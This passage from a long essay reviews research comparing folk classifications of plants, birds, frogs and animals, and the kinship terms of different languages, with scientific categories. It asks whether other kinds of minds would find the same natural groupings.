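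The two standards often can't be told apart. If only one species of a genus grows in a valley, the villagers' name for it matches both the species and the genus. Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, combines the two in the term "generic species" and says that these groups are usually as obvious to a modern scientist as to local people. This is plausible where each genus has one conspicuous local member, but places with many similar species in a genus are a harder test.

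For 59 per cent of the 1966 categories, those that either matched a species or split one, a botanist who heard the Tzeltal name could work out the species. This figure is compatible with both the original conclusion and its reversal. The 1966 paper overstated the disagreement by counting splits as mismatches, but the 82 categories that lumped species together were a real difference, and changing the rank did not remove them.

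### Birds, trees, herbs and frogs

Folk and scientific categories match closely for birds. Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, compared the folk generics of three unrelated languages with a standard checklist of the world's birds published in 1974. The languages were Anindilyakwa, from an island off northern Australia; Tlingit, from south-east Alaska; and Zapotec. Exact matches made up 55 of the 77 categories in Anindilyakwa (71 per cent), 76 of the 86 in Tlingit (88 per cent) and 51 of the 68 in Zapotec (75 per cent).

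They used the looser standard, under which a category matched if it contained all the local members of some scientific group and nothing else, whether that group was a species, a genus, a family or an order. A single name for all the local pigeons would count as a match. The Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija* failed because it includes two kites, an eagle and a falcon but leaves out another falcon. Scientific classification has changed, partly because of genetic research, but replacing the 1974 checklist with the 2023 edition changed the totals by no more than two categories in any of the languages.

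Folk names for trees matched scientific species nearly as well in a study that compared local experts with botanists. Zhao, Brofeldt and colleagues (2016), in *Can Community Members Identify Tropical Tree Species*, marked out 60 plots in a mountain forest in Yunnan, southwest China. Three men from a nearby Yi village identified the trees without books or other aids. Two botanists identified the same 1,071 trees separately, using reference works and preserved specimens.

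The botanists distinguished 161 kinds of tree, and the villagers' names matched 111 of them one to one. The villagers grouped another 27 species under 11 names, but each of those names corresponded to a scientific genus, so Wilson and Kemp would have counted them as matches too. The villagers used more than one name for only two species. They had no name for 58 of the individual trees, which belonged to 32 species.

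Local plant names do not match species this closely in every forest. Zhao and colleagues found five earlier studies that compared local people's identifications of plant species with botanists'. Three reported a close correspondence, but in the other two, both from Indonesian rainforest, the researchers could not consistently match local names to species.

Liu's team interviewed 56 Mongol herders in 13 villages and recorded 146 names for 120 kinds of wild plant. The paper reports a correspondence of 82 per cent, but this is just 120 divided by 146. The figure would be the same if the herders had assigned the names to plants at random, so it doesn't measure how closely the names match species.

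A better figure is the 78 names, or 53 per cent, that each belonged to one kind of plant with no other name. Even this understates the agreement, because many of the remaining names were synonyms. The herders had three names for one species of willow, for example, but all three grouped the same plants together. Most names that covered several species stayed within one genus. An exception was *tumur zhanggu*, which covered a water plant and a creeping land plant from different families. Herders often use *zhanggu* in the names of plants with prickly fruit.

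But the reserve has about 350 species of vascular plants (ferns, conifers and flowering plants), so the recorded names cover only about a third of them. A percentage calculated from the names excludes the rest. If the herders regard those other species as "grass", their classification matches the botanists' less closely than that percentage suggests.

Frogs show this more clearly. In *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa*, Phaka, Netherlands and colleagues (2019) showed 13 isiZulu speakers photographs of all 58 local species. The speakers had six names between them, none of which referred to a single species. *Idwi* matched the local clawed frogs exactly, and *uvete* matched a genus of grass frogs. The other four names covered several genera or families. *Iselesele* was used for smooth-skinned frogs and any others that had no other name.

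The researchers also give a figure of three exact matches out of nine, after adding three names from other sources. They had adapted one of these, *ukassina*, from the scientific name *Kassina*, so it hardly counts as independent agreement. The match is very poor by the standard of Mayr's birds, although the six names do pick out recognizable kinds of frog and the researchers emphasize the similarities between the Zulu and scientific systems. "Living kinds" is too broad a category for a general claim about agreement, at least at the level of species.

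The results also depend on whom researchers ask. Mayr described his hunters as superb woodsmen, and the Yi villagers chose their three representatives for their experience of the forest. The Zulu participants had volunteered out of an interest in wildlife, and they discussed each name until everyone approved it, so the results leave out any disagreement among them. By contrast, Boster describes research on American students who shared botanists' vocabulary but knew little about what many of the words referred to. They knew that maples, oaks and elms were trees but often could not identify one. The close matches in the fieldwork show what a community's experts can distinguish, and other members may know much less.

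### Trees, bugs and other life forms

Above the generic rank, folk categories often have no scientific counterpart. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, and botanists recognize no group that contains all the trees and nothing else. "Bug" also matches no scientific group in its everyday sense, which can include spiders and worms as well as insects. Yet according to Ludwig, Atran argues that categories such as "tree" and "bug" recur in folk taxonomies in many parts of the world.

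If Atran is right, folk categories can match across cultures even when they match scientific ones poorly. "Tree" is one of Wentworth's favourite examples of a natural abstraction, and it could be one even though it is useless for tracing ancestry. Scientists and villagers may want to predict different things. But researchers then can't use scientific taxonomy to compare cultures at the rank of "tree", and have to compare the folk categories directly with each other.

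The Tzeltal divide most plants into trees, grasses, vines and herbs. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven listed 194 specific categories under *te'*, the word for tree, 138 of them directly beneath it. A scientific classification has many more levels. Boster calculates that repeatedly splitting 512 generics in two until each is separate would produce 511 groups above the generic rank; a folk taxonomy typically names about ten.

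People may recognize some of the missing groups without naming them, so the lack of a name is weak evidence that they lack the concept. Hong notes that Berlin's team introduced the term "covert taxa" for such groups because people described certain species as "companions" and sorted organisms into fairly stable unnamed groups.

The levels that do have names may be less orderly than they look. Most English speakers would agree that a scrub oak is a kind of oak and that an oak is a kind of tree, but they would call a scrub oak a shrub. Boster also reports an objection by the anthropologist Robert Randall that an interviewer may assemble a neat hierarchy from someone's answers about what is a kind of what, even if that person has no such hierarchy in mind. An interviewer could similarly get someone to say that chickens eat worms and that people eat chickens, but this would not show that the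 person had a theory of food chains.

The anthropologist Cecil Brown argued from 1977 onwards that languages add life-form names in a fairly regular order. Among plants, "tree" comes first, followed by a name for small herbaceous plants, and later by names such as "vine" and "bush". Among animals, "bird", "fish" and "snake" come before "mammal" and "wug", Brown's blend of "worm" and "bug". If this is right, languages with different numbers of life-form names still take them from the same short list. That would fit Maxwell's "useful abstraction hypothesis".

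Critics with detailed knowledge of three languages, Sinama, Sahaptin and Tzeltal, replied that their data did not confirm the sequence. They considered Brown's sources too unreliable and not detailed enough to test it, and his definition of a life form too loose. He defined some life forms by an organism's shape, others by its habitat or use, and others by its lack of any of these features. Allowing so many kinds of category could make different languages look alike.

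Some languages also lack life-form categories that English speakers might think unavoidable. Anindilyakwa has no word for birds. Its speakers put them in *wurrajija*, a category of "winged creatures and others" that also contains bats and most kinds of insect (Wilson and Kemp). Yet the same speakers' generics matched scientific bird groups 71 per cent of the time.

Other groupings cut across the ranks. Stringer describes a Cherokee category called "smellers", which contains 14 species of strong-smelling plants from four families, and another for plants with burrs, which contains 15 species from eight families. The Kaluli of Papua New Guinea classify birds by appearance, but also by sound. A Kaluli man told an anthropologist that "to you they are birds, to me they are voices in the forest". The seven sound groups include birds that whistle, birds that weep and birds that say their own names.

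Berlin's team treated such groupings as special-purpose classifications and compared only the general-purpose one with science. Stringer objects that the Kaluli system is fundamental to how people there understand birds. Setting it aside seems fair if the question is whether the Kaluli also have a classification like ours, which they do. But then even a perfect score would show only that two peoples share one of their classifications, which might not be the one they rely on most.

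### What counts as an animal

Disagreement is greatest at the top of the hierarchy, even among neighbours who speak the same language. In 2018 Hong visited 23 ethnolinguistic groups in southwest China. In each, he asked knowledgeable speakers for the local animal names at every level and picked the most inclusive one. He then showed 10 to 25 people pictures of local animals, including sheep, bears, owls, magpies, bees, earthworms and frogs, and asked whether that name covered each one. He also asked Mandarin speakers about *dongwu*, the standard Chinese word for "animal". The paper discusses words for "plant" too, but all the pictures were of animals.

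Everyone agreed on the generic names, and the Mandarin speakers also all agreed that all the creatures were *dongwu*. In every other community, people disagreed about which animals the most inclusive word covered. Among the Yi of Puxiongzhen, in Sichuan, 42 per cent applied it to all the animals, 33 per cent to mammals and birds but not to bugs, and 25 per cent to mammals alone.

People disagreed, but they generally included or excluded a whole life form at a time, apart from a few borderline creatures such as bats, mice and snakes. None of the Yi included mammals and bugs while leaving out birds. The villagers chose among three meanings for the word, although the pictures allowed a vast number of combinations. This resembles Wentworth's claim that the available concepts are roughly discrete. However, the villagers all lived in the same region, and the Anindilyakwa category of birds, bats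 and insects shows that other meanings are possible.

Hong's explanation is that ordinary conversation gives people too little evidence of what the broadest words mean. Villagers often talk about bears or spiders, but they seldom have reason to discuss what the two have in common. A biology teacher can teach a whole class the broad meaning of "animal" by saying that cats, sparrows and crows are all animals. Religious texts can do the same with stories about the creation of all living things. Many of Hong's interviewees said they had learned the word *dongwu* at school.

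The Lisu, who live in the same region, vary by area in their exposure to Christianity. Missionaries arrived in Fugong County in the 1920s, and more than 60 per cent of the population were active Christians by the early 2000s. The missionaries coined the term *huashihuazhi*, literally "all kinds of meat", to mean animals in general. Of 22 people Hong interviewed in Fugong, 18 knew the term, and 14 of those applied it to all animals. In Liukuzhen, about 130 kilometres away, where churches are scarce, only 2 of 18 people had heard of it.

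This is good evidence that a church can spread a word and keep its meaning fairly uniform, but weaker evidence about categories. Most people in Liukuzhen didn't know the word *huashihuazhi*, rather than giving it a narrower meaning. They may still have had a concept of animals in general without a word for it.

Hong also scored 192 people from 1 to 3 by how many of the three groups (mammals, birds and bugs) their broadest word covered. Mandarin speakers and the Lisu of Fugong scored about one point higher than everyone else, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 1.75. Age, sex and years of schooling made no significant difference. The schooling result fits poorly with the simple idea that education broadens everyone's categories. Lessons in Mandarin may teach pupils what *dongwu* covers without changing what the nearest word in their own language covers. Because the analysis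 compares just two communities with all the others, it cannot separate the effects of school and church from anything else that is unusual about those two.

Written Chinese shows the same instability over a longer period. The *Erya*, a dictionary compiled between the fourth and second centuries BC, has separate chapters for grasses, trees, bugs, fish, birds, wild beasts and domestic animals, but no word for animals in general. *Family Sayings of Confucius* uses *chong*, the dictionary's word for bugs, for the whole animal kingdom. It lists 360 kinds each of feathered, furred, shelled, scaled and bare-skinned *chong*, and ranks human beings as the finest of the bare-skinned kinds. Other writers of the same period used the word only for bugs. Hong suspects that few ordinary people encountered the broad sense, because it appeared mostly in philosophical texts.

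English usage is no more settled, despite centuries of schooling and Bible reading. Stringer notes that "animal" sometimes includes humans, sometimes excludes them, and sometimes means only mammals. People who say "animals and birds" use the word much as a quarter of the Yi villagers used theirs.

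## Why unconnected peoples sort organisms alike

In one of Berlin's classroom demonstrations, a student sorted a heap of brightly coloured bird skins from the Amazon. In a passage that Ludwig quotes, Berlin reported that the student's piles always matched those of ornithologists and those of the Awajún and Wambis, the two peoples of northern Peru who had supplied the birds. He concluded that all these people were recognizing divisions that already exist in nature.

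The match could also arise because students, ornithologists and Amazonian hunters have much the same eyes and brains, which could lead them to the same piles even if there were many reasonable ways to sort the birds. Or it could arise from shared needs, since people everywhere have to find food and avoid danger and may find the same distinctions useful. All three explanations predict that people will agree, but they make different predictions about a mind with other senses, habits of thought or needs.

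### Experiments with Amazonian birds

Boster describes three experiments that he and his colleagues ran on this question. People in the same community often disagree about what to call an organism, but researchers usually compare "the" folk classification with the scientific one as if everyone used the same names. In the first experiment, in 1986, Boster, Berlin and J. P. O'Neill used this disagreement as data.

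Researchers laid out bird specimens on long tables and asked Awajún and Wambis people to name each one. They then scored every pair of birds by how much their names overlapped, from 0 if the two had no names in common to 1 if people named both in the same way. A high score meant that people tended to confuse the two birds. People confused birds that are close relatives in scientific classification more than distant ones.

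One set of specimens contained songbirds, or passerines, such as flycatchers, thrushes and tanagers. The other contained birds from the remaining orders, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers. The match with scientific classification was closer for the non-passerines.

In 1987 Boster repeated the comparison with people who had no names for the birds. American undergraduates with no training in zoology and no experience of South American birds sorted 15 of the songbirds and 15 of the others. They did a successive pile sort, in which each person's groupings at finer and coarser levels form a complete branching tree of similarities. Boster had chosen the specimens so that the scientific classifications of the two sets had the same structure.

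The students, the Awajún, the Wambis and the scientists agreed to a "considerable extent", though Boster's review gives no figure. Again, they agreed less about the songbirds. So people can see much of the same order among birds without having hunted them or learned their names. However, most Americans have seen pictures of hawks, toucans and woodpeckers and know their names, which could have guided some of the students' piles.

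### Why agreement was weaker for songbirds

Songbirds are the largest order of birds and the one that diversified most recently. Lineages that separated recently have had less time to diverge, so the differences between them tend to be smaller. Boster and his colleagues concluded that classifications are similar only to the extent that the natural order is clear.

This pattern is better evidence for structure in the world than agreement alone. If people agreed only because human brains impose the same scheme on whatever they see, they would have no obvious reason to agree less about songbirds. The task and the structure of the scientific classification were the same, but the birds were different. The result also fits the earlier example of two species at a lake, where only reliable clues guaranteed that different minds could recover the same species.

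Still, how clear a gap is depends on who perceives it. Hawks, toucans and woodpeckers differ greatly in size and bill shape, which people easily see. Someone sorting by song might find the songbirds no harder to sort than the others. Two scientific trees with the same structure may also contain different amounts of variation, since a family in one order may be much more varied than a family in another. The birds themselves evidently contribute to the agreement, but these two experiments cannot show how much human perception adds.

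The third experiment, in 1989, came closer to answering that. It began with a question from Roy D'Andrade, another anthropologist. Suppose three people compare a gull, a jay and a cardinal. One notices that only the gull has webbed feet, another that only the gull has a long bill for catching fish, and the third that only the gull has no crest. All three set the gull apart, for different reasons. Because the gull has all three features, they could hardly have grouped the birds any other way, so we learn little from their agreement about how they think.

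This outcome would be more encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis because it would mean that minds that notice quite different things can still form the same groups, much as a redundant latent can be recovered from any one part of the data.

Boster and D'Andrade took 16 measurements of size and colour from the specimens. Some biologists calculate classifications from measurements like these. Boster and D'Andrade instead started from each group's classification and estimated how much weight its members had given to each measurement. Within each set of birds, the Awajún, the Wambis, the students and the scientists relied on the same features. But all of them used different features for the songbirds than for the other birds.

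People used the same features as one another, as we would expect if they agree because they see alike. The experiment did not find people using different features to reach the same groups, as in the example of the gull. But the features they used changed between the two sets of birds, whereas a fixed human preference for colour, say, would have led them to use colour for both. The change suggests that people look for whatever best divides the birds in front of them, which is how Boster and D'Andrade interpreted it. Another kind of mind would have reason to do the same if it could perceive those features. The estimates of which features people used need some caution, because when two measurements rise and fall together it is hard to tell which one a person used.

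Boster found that the birds themselves had a similar influence on ratings the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had collected from Berkeley students, who judged how typical various birds were of birds in general. The ratings correlated more closely with how many related species a bird had than with how common it was locally or how often it appeared in print. The students rated songbirds, the largest order of birds, as especially typical.

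### Sorting and reasoning in Guatemala and Michigan

Later studies extended the comparison beyond birds. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2004) summarizes sorting tasks with Americans, the Menominee of Wisconsin, and the Itzaj and other Maya of Guatemala and Mexico. Participants put pictures or specimens into groups that "go together by nature". They then merged the groups into larger ones, and split them into smaller ones, for as long as the results seemed natural. The researchers turned each person's piles into a tree and averaged the trees within each community.

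The correlation between these averages and scientific classification was about 0.75 at the rank of generics such as oak and robin, and about 0.5 when higher ranks were included. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two classifications have in common, roughly 56 per cent and 25 per cent. The figures combine mammals, birds, reptiles, trees, palms and freshwater fish, so they don't show which groups of organisms people agreed about most. Averaging also removes individual quirks, so a typical villager would probably match the scientists less well than the community as a whole does.

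Much of the mismatch came from people's attention to size. The Itzaj also use one name for swallows and swifts, which look alike but are not close relatives, and they group venomous coral snakes with vipers.

Classifying organisms is useful partly because it lets people extend what they know. Someone who learns that one cow can catch a disease may reasonably suspect that all cows can, but not that all animals can. If such guesses are safest at one rank, that rank is the most informative. Rosch's research in the 1970s suggested that this rank might vary. She had expected American students to use categories like "maple" and "trout" most readily, but they used "tree" and "fish". People in small farming communities seemed to use Berlin's generics most readily.

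In *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (1997), Atran, Estin and colleagues tested the idea on 12 Itzaj aged 50 to 80 and 21 people aged 17 to 25 raised in Michigan. Each person answered more than 50 questions of the same form. For example, if all black vultures can catch a certain blood disease, can all other birds catch it, only a few, or none? The diseases had invented names, so nobody could know the answer. Some of the Michigan group's questions were about proteins or enzymes instead.

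In both groups, confidence dropped sharply when the conclusion went above the generic rank. People were much more willing to reason from red squirrels to all squirrels than from squirrels to all mammals, though the Itzaj answered "all" to questions of the first kind only 49 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of the variation in answers explained by each division between ranks.

| Division between conclusions | Itzaj | Michigan |
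|---|---|---|
| Generic or narrower, against life form or broader | 37.2 | 19.5 |
| Life form or narrower, against all plants or all animals | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Narrower than the generic, against generic or broader | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The size of the group people reasoned from mattered much less. They were about as willing to draw a conclusion about all vultures from one small variety of vulture as from a larger group of vultures. Experience seems to explain the smaller differences in the table. The Michigan participants gave some extra weight to life forms such as "tree", while the Itzaj, who have tended their forest for centuries, gave a little extra weight to finer distinctions, mainly among trees.

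The Michigan result is surprising because many Americans can hardly recognize the generics they reason about. Atran mentions a nature walk on which American students called 75 per cent of the species they saw just "tree". In the 2004 paper, an honours student asked to list trees offered "Christmas tree" and then wondered whether that was a kind of tree. Atran explains the result by proposing that people are born expecting the living world to consist of kinds at this rank, each with its own hidden nature. On this view, Americans who cannot tell a beech from an elm still assume that the important biological facts are about beeches and elms.

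A simpler possibility is that participants were following the names. In both lists, the narrower names were generally built from the generic name, as "red squirrel" contains "squirrel", but "squirrel" does not contain "mammal". Confidence dropped where the words stopped overlapping. Americans might also have learned from dogs and cats that such names are informative, and applied the lesson to trees. Atran replies that language can only signal where an expectation applies, not create it. Even if he is right, people could have learned the expectation from familiar animals, so it need not be inborn.

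The study is therefore good evidence that two very different communities expect the same rank to be informative. It is weaker evidence about why they do, and it doesn't show that they would put the same organisms into each category.

### Real gaps between species

Berlin's explanation depends on species being real, which some biologists denied. In 1949 Benjamin Burma argued that lines of descent are continuous, so any division of them into species is arbitrary. Mayr answered that the gaps between local populations are striking even if their ancestry is continuous. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different scales. Over millions of years one species may shade into another, but most people only see species on a local scale. In a single valley, over a few generations, the members of one species generally breed with each other and not with other species.

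A non-human observer in the same valley should then find the same species, as long as it can detect some of the many traits that distinguish them. The explanation also predicts where agreement should fail. Ludwig notes that many plants commonly hybridize and that many microbes do not reproduce sexually at all, so Mayr's test of which organisms interbreed doesn't always give a clear answer.

Soil is as physical as any bird, but it has no obvious clusters for different peoples to discover. Its texture varies continuously from fine clay to gravel, and its colour varies just as gradually and largely independently of texture, so neither is a good guide to the other. The K'ekchi Maya corn farmers Boster once worked with therefore classified soil by their own needs, dividing it mainly into good earth and bad earth according to whether corn would grow there.

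Some of the best evidence for real gaps comes from cases in which local people and scientists at first disagreed. Wilson and Kemp report that the Iban of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, which Western botanists separated only after a recent genetic study. According to Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, the Irula of southern India recognized eight kinds in a genus of grasses where botanists recognized seven, and DNA then confirmed that the extra one, *sunai pul*, was a separate species. A bias shared by all humans cannot easily explain these cases, because the scientists had not made the distinctions themselves and the genetic evidence did not depend on anyone's eyesight. But these are only two cases, and people are more likely to publicize a folk distinction that genetics confirms than one that it does not.

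### A shared human way of thinking

Atran accepts that the world contributes to agreement between cultures but gives much more weight to the mind. In 1981 he wrote that separate cultures produce similar groupings because they use "identical cognitive processing over similar empirical domains". His strongest examples are widespread categories with no scientific counterpart, such as "tree".

He also questions whether scientific classification is independent of folk classification. European naturalists began with the folk categories of their own region. They had no need to distinguish a genus from a species until explorers brought back thousands of unfamiliar organisms, which the naturalists often placed with the most similar European kind. A Maya farmer and a botanist may therefore agree partly because botanists took some of their categories from European farmers.

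Modern biologists classify by ancestry, with the help of genetics, while their predecessors relied more on appearance. If folk names follow human perception, they should fit the older classification better. Wilson and Kemp tested this with the bird names of their three languages by trying to predict whether each pair of species shared a name.

In all three languages, the best single predictor of whether two birds share a name was their distance in the 1974 checklist, meaning how far up its hierarchy one must go to find a group containing both. It did better than distance in the 2023 checklist and much better than distance on an evolutionary tree. A set of 11 body measurements, such as mass and the lengths of the bill, leg and tail, also did better than the evolutionary tree, although it left out colour. Adding these measurements to the 1974 checklist improved the predictions. For example,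 the little eagle and the whistling kite belong to different families in that checklist but have similar bodies, and Anindilyakwa speakers use one name for both. Adding the measurements raised the estimated probability that these two birds share a name from 0.39 to 0.66.

Wilson and Kemp conclude that folk and scientific categories match largely because the same human senses shaped both, and that the match has declined as scientists have turned to traits people can't see. The test does show that folk names don't track ancestry as such, but a bird's bill length is as real as its ancestry, and a machine could measure it. A non-human mind that examined birds' bodies might arrive at the folk categories, while one that examined only their genes might prefer the modern ones. The older checklist's advantage is also modest, since it barely affected the number of exact matches.

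A stronger reason to credit the human mind is that people's beliefs about living kinds go beyond what they can see. In studies in the United States, Mexico, Guatemala and Brazil, even four-year-olds said that calves raised among pigs would still be cows. Adults treat a tadpole and a frog as the same animal. In Atran's example, people reason that a three-legged albino tiger cub is by nature a large, striped, four-legged animal. He traces such beliefs to a part of the mind that evolved for thinking about plants and animals, and doubts that other animals can make the same inferences.

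If Atran is right, a mind without this inborn system might notice the same clusters but have no special expectation that each has a hidden nature. It might treat "oak" as one convenient summary among many. But in Atran's account, humans evolved this expectation because it let our ancestors predict many important properties of the organisms around them, while the finer details of evolutionary relationships would have been of little use. The expectation would hardly have helped them unless organisms really did fall into informative groups. Evolution could then have built into humans what another mind would have to learn, so even an inborn system is partly evidence about the world.

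### Practical use

Eugene Hunn's research in the 1970s on how the Tzeltal classify animals helped build the case for universal categories. In 1982 he argued that he and his colleagues had treated the people they studied as disinterested intellectuals and taken their practical wisdom for granted. On this account, cultures sort organisms alike where they have similar uses for them.

How people use organisms certainly explains some categories. The Tzeltal word *bol lu'* covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or simply unknown, which have little in common except that people should not eat them. The Itzaj treat some trees with toxic sap as varieties of a single kind, though botanists place them in different genera. They also divide mahogany into "red" and "white", although the red appears no redder than the white. They prefer the red for its deeper grain, and Atran suggests that the colour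 names come from the traditional colours of the good east wind and the deceptive north wind.

But use explains generics less well. The Itzaj have categories for many plants that they don't use, and they group the wild tapir with horses and donkeys, as zoologists do, although they use these animals very differently. These facts count against the idea that use alone produces the general classification. The sorting tasks are weaker evidence, because people asked to group things that "go together by nature" are unlikely to make a pile of edible plants.

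Other researchers have been wary of choosing sides. Posey, who studied how the Kayapó of Brazil classify insects and related animals, agreed that his colleagues had neglected practical use but found Hunn's attack on hierarchical models needlessly polemical. Hays (1982), in *Utilitarian/Adaptationist Explanations of Folk Biological Classification*, thought such explanations might help once researchers had resolved their problems of theory, method and evidence. He described them as concerning the value of what people do as a result of making a distinction. This is a demanding standard. Almost any plant is useful for something, but a researcher would have to show that people who distinguish two plants treat them differently and benefit from doing so.

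Organisms that differ in one useful respect often differ in many others, so minds with different purposes may divide them in the same way. If our categories depended only on how we use organisms, a mind that did not fear snakes, farm or eat would have little reason to share them. It might need very different categories, or none for most organisms.

### Many real patterns

This possibility is central to what Ludwig calls his pluralist account. Berlin held that one way of dividing up a region's plants and animals stands out as more natural than any other. Ludwig replies that nature contains many real patterns, in anatomy, behaviour, ecology, genes and ancestry. These patterns do not always coincide, but cultures agree when they do.

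Ludwig's main example is the jaguar. Itzaj hunters may recognize it by its shape, behaviour and place in the forest, while zoologists also consider its genes and ancestry. Their shared criteria could explain why they agree, just as two stamp collectors who both sort by country and date will produce similar albums. But Ludwig also imagines someone who cares only about how likely an animal is to attack and what to do on meeting it. He argues that this person would pick out the same animals without using any of the zoologists' criteria.

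To explain this, Ludwig borrows the idea of a stable property cluster from the philosopher Matthew Slater. Some properties are like a group of friends who go everywhere together, so that anyone who sees a few of them at the shops can expect to find the rest. In symbols, if Φ is the whole cluster and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are parts of it, then

Φ₁ ⇒ Φ, Φ₂ ⇒ Φ, and so on for many of the parts,

where the arrow means "makes probable". Two peoples may notice entirely different parts, but each part leads to the same whole. This closely resembles the redundancy condition for a natural latent. It is also the situation that D'Andrade imagined with the gull, which the bird experiments did not find because everyone used the same features.

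The jaguar is a weaker example than Ludwig suggests. Pumas live in many of the same forests, and someone who cared only about danger might put both cats in the same category. Different criteria lead to the same category only if each is precise enough to separate the animal from its neighbours.

In other cases, grouping organisms by ancestry gives a different result from grouping them by other similarities. The Itzaj class bats with birds, as many other peoples do. Bats are mammals by ancestry, but they share wings, light bones, a similar range of sizes and many of the same enemies with birds. Both also eat insects and spread the seeds of fruit. These similarities may be more useful than ancestry for predicting what happens in a forest. A zoologist can accept all of them and still classify bats with mammals.

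Zapotec speakers in the Mexican village of San Miguel Tiltepec have no word for all birds. Their nearest equivalent, *vigini*, covers 109 of the 209 local species and leaves out very small ones such as hummingbirds and large ones such as hawks. Other categories, some partly overlapping with *vigini*, include birds of the night, birds that live mostly on the ground, and birds common in villages and fields. Ludwig treats these categories as records of what the villagers know about their surroundings, whereas Berlin would have seen a failure to find natural divisions.

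A pattern can also hold in one place but not in another. The Tzeltal mushroom category *tsa' wakax* covers small, brownish, short-lived mushrooms that grow in grassland and appear between June and October. In the highlands of Chiapas, a few of these features probably predict the others. Elsewhere they may not, so a mycologist who studies mushrooms worldwide has little use for the category. A non-human mind might therefore share it only after learning about the same highlands.

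The philosopher John Dupré goes further with his "promiscuous realism", which includes categories that serve everyday purposes such as cooking. A cook's category of nuts can include peanuts, which botanists class with beans, and the similarities in taste and texture are real. Dupré sees no reason to expect folk categories to converge on scientific ones. Ludwig objects that they often do. In one of Hunn's counts, 92 per cent of Tzeltal generics for vertebrates matched scientific categories one to one. A theory that only permits many classifications doesn't explain why so many peoples choose the same one. The clusters explain this agreement, since most vertebrates differ from their neighbours in many ways at once.

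Pluralism differs from relativism, the view that cultures can divide up nature however they like, although Berlin would have regarded it as a retreat into relativism. The anthropologist Mary Douglas came close to relativism when she denied that nature could provide the basis for any system of classification. Pluralists hold that people's interests determine which patterns in nature they pay attention to but do not create those patterns. A pluralist can therefore say that someone who takes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one has made a mistake, whatever their culture believes.

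Scientists make such choices too. In 2011 two zoologists classified hoofed mammals using a definition of species that emphasizes ancestry, which doubled the number of recognized species in the family that includes cattle and antelopes. Critics objected partly on practical grounds. Splitting a species makes each population look smaller, and conservation rules may then forbid rescuing one population by breeding it with another. If zoologists can disagree about how many species of antelope there are, a non-human mind could disagree with some of them without having missed anything about the animals.

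Pluralism predicts that such a mind would agree with us about some organisms and disagree about others. Ludwig borrows the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall's description of natural kinds as "categorical bottlenecks", categories that would serve both us and "a wide range of alternative agents". This is close to Wentworth's hypothesis, but it doesn't imply that most human categories will qualify. Jaguars are a good candidate and *bol lu'* is a poor one. Whether the category of bats and birds qualifies would depend on what the other mind wanted to know.

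Pluralists can explain any result after the fact by saying that the patterns must have coincided where two peoples agree and differed where they disagree. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to measure the patterns first. They could record how closely the groupings of a set of animals by anatomy, diet, behaviour and DNA match, and then predict how well people who have never met will agree about those animals. The songbird experiments were a rough version of this test, because the birds' evolutionary history gave an independent reason to expect less agreement about them.

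## How languages divide up relatives

Villagers in New Guinea and Mexico see different birds, so researchers had to compare their categories indirectly, through scientific classification. Relatives are easier to compare because both places have mothers and mothers' sisters, whatever the local languages call them.

### Kin types and the genealogical grid

A kin type is a position defined by genealogical links, such as mother's brother. A kin term is a word for one or more kin types. English "aunt", for example, covers both mother's sister and father's sister.

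Human reproduction gives every society the same kin types. *Kinship and Human Thought* (Levinson 2012) starts from a few primary relations: father, mother, partner, brother, sister, son and daughter. Each of these relatives can have relatives of the same kinds, so the network can extend indefinitely. Anthropologists chart it as a genealogical grid and record which positions share a term in a given language.

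There are five ways to group a person's mother, mother's sister and father's sister, and the standard types of kinship system use four of them. The table follows the descriptions in *Kin Against Kin* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2021). Parallel cousins are the children of a mother's sister or a father's brother, and cross-cousins are the children of a mother's brother or a father's sister.

| Type | Mother, mother's sister, father's sister | Siblings and cousins |
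|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian | All together | Siblings and all cousins together |
| Iroquois | Mother with her sister; father's sister apart | Siblings with parallel cousins; cross-cousins apart |
| English | Mother apart; both aunts together | Siblings apart; all cousins together |
| Latin | All apart | Siblings apart; a separate category for each kind of cousin |

Most of these systems also separate males from females. Older books call the Latin type "Sudanese" and the English type "Eskimo", a name some Inuit people find offensive. None of the standard types uses the fifth possibility, which would have one word for both mother and father's sister and a different word for mother's sister.

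Two other types, Crow and Omaha, use the same term for some relatives of different generations. In an Omaha system, a mother's brother and his son share a term. Both are men of the mother's family line, which matters a great deal where people trace descent through men. Levinson relates that in 1860 Lewis Henry Morgan, a founder of the study of kinship, heard an Iowa man on a Nebraska reservation call a small boy "uncle". Morgan spent much of his life finding out how such systems work.

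Languages differ more sharply in their words for siblings. English "brother" and "sister" distinguish siblings only by sex, while Indonesian *kakak* (elder sibling) and *adik* (younger sibling) distinguish them only by relative age. *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025) describes how Javanese combines the two, with separate words for an elder brother and an elder sister but only one for a younger sibling. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) lists nine sibling meanings, such as "sibling", "brother" and "elder brother", in eight languages. Each meaning has a word in at least one of the languages, but no language has words for all nine.

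When the Tzeltal split a botanical species into several kinds, a botanist could still work out the species from the Tzeltal name. But "brother" and *kakak* (older sibling) can't be worked out from each other, because one depends on sex and the other on relative age. If the four kinds of sibling are equally common, knowing that someone is a brother gives no information about whether he is a *kakak* or an *adik* (younger sibling).

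Differences between kin terms can cause translation mistakes. When Khalilia and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "my sister is ten years older than me", its Javanese translation meant "my younger sibling is ten years older than me". But English speakers understand "elder sibling" even though English has no single word for it. These differences are therefore better evidence about which categories people name than about which ones they can think of.

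### Whether the grid is a Western idea

The anthropologist David Schneider objected that Europeans and Americans think of relatives in terms of genealogy, as people connected by birth, and that anthropologists had wrongly assumed everyone else does too.

Some kin terms fit his objection. Arabic dialects distinguish "breastfeeding brothers" from brothers by birth. The Mopan Maya of Guatemala use one word for an elder brother and a father's younger brother. According to Passmore and colleagues (2021), this overlap reflects cultural roles in providing for children. The speakers may have a single simple idea in mind, even though the pairing looks arbitrary on a genealogical grid.

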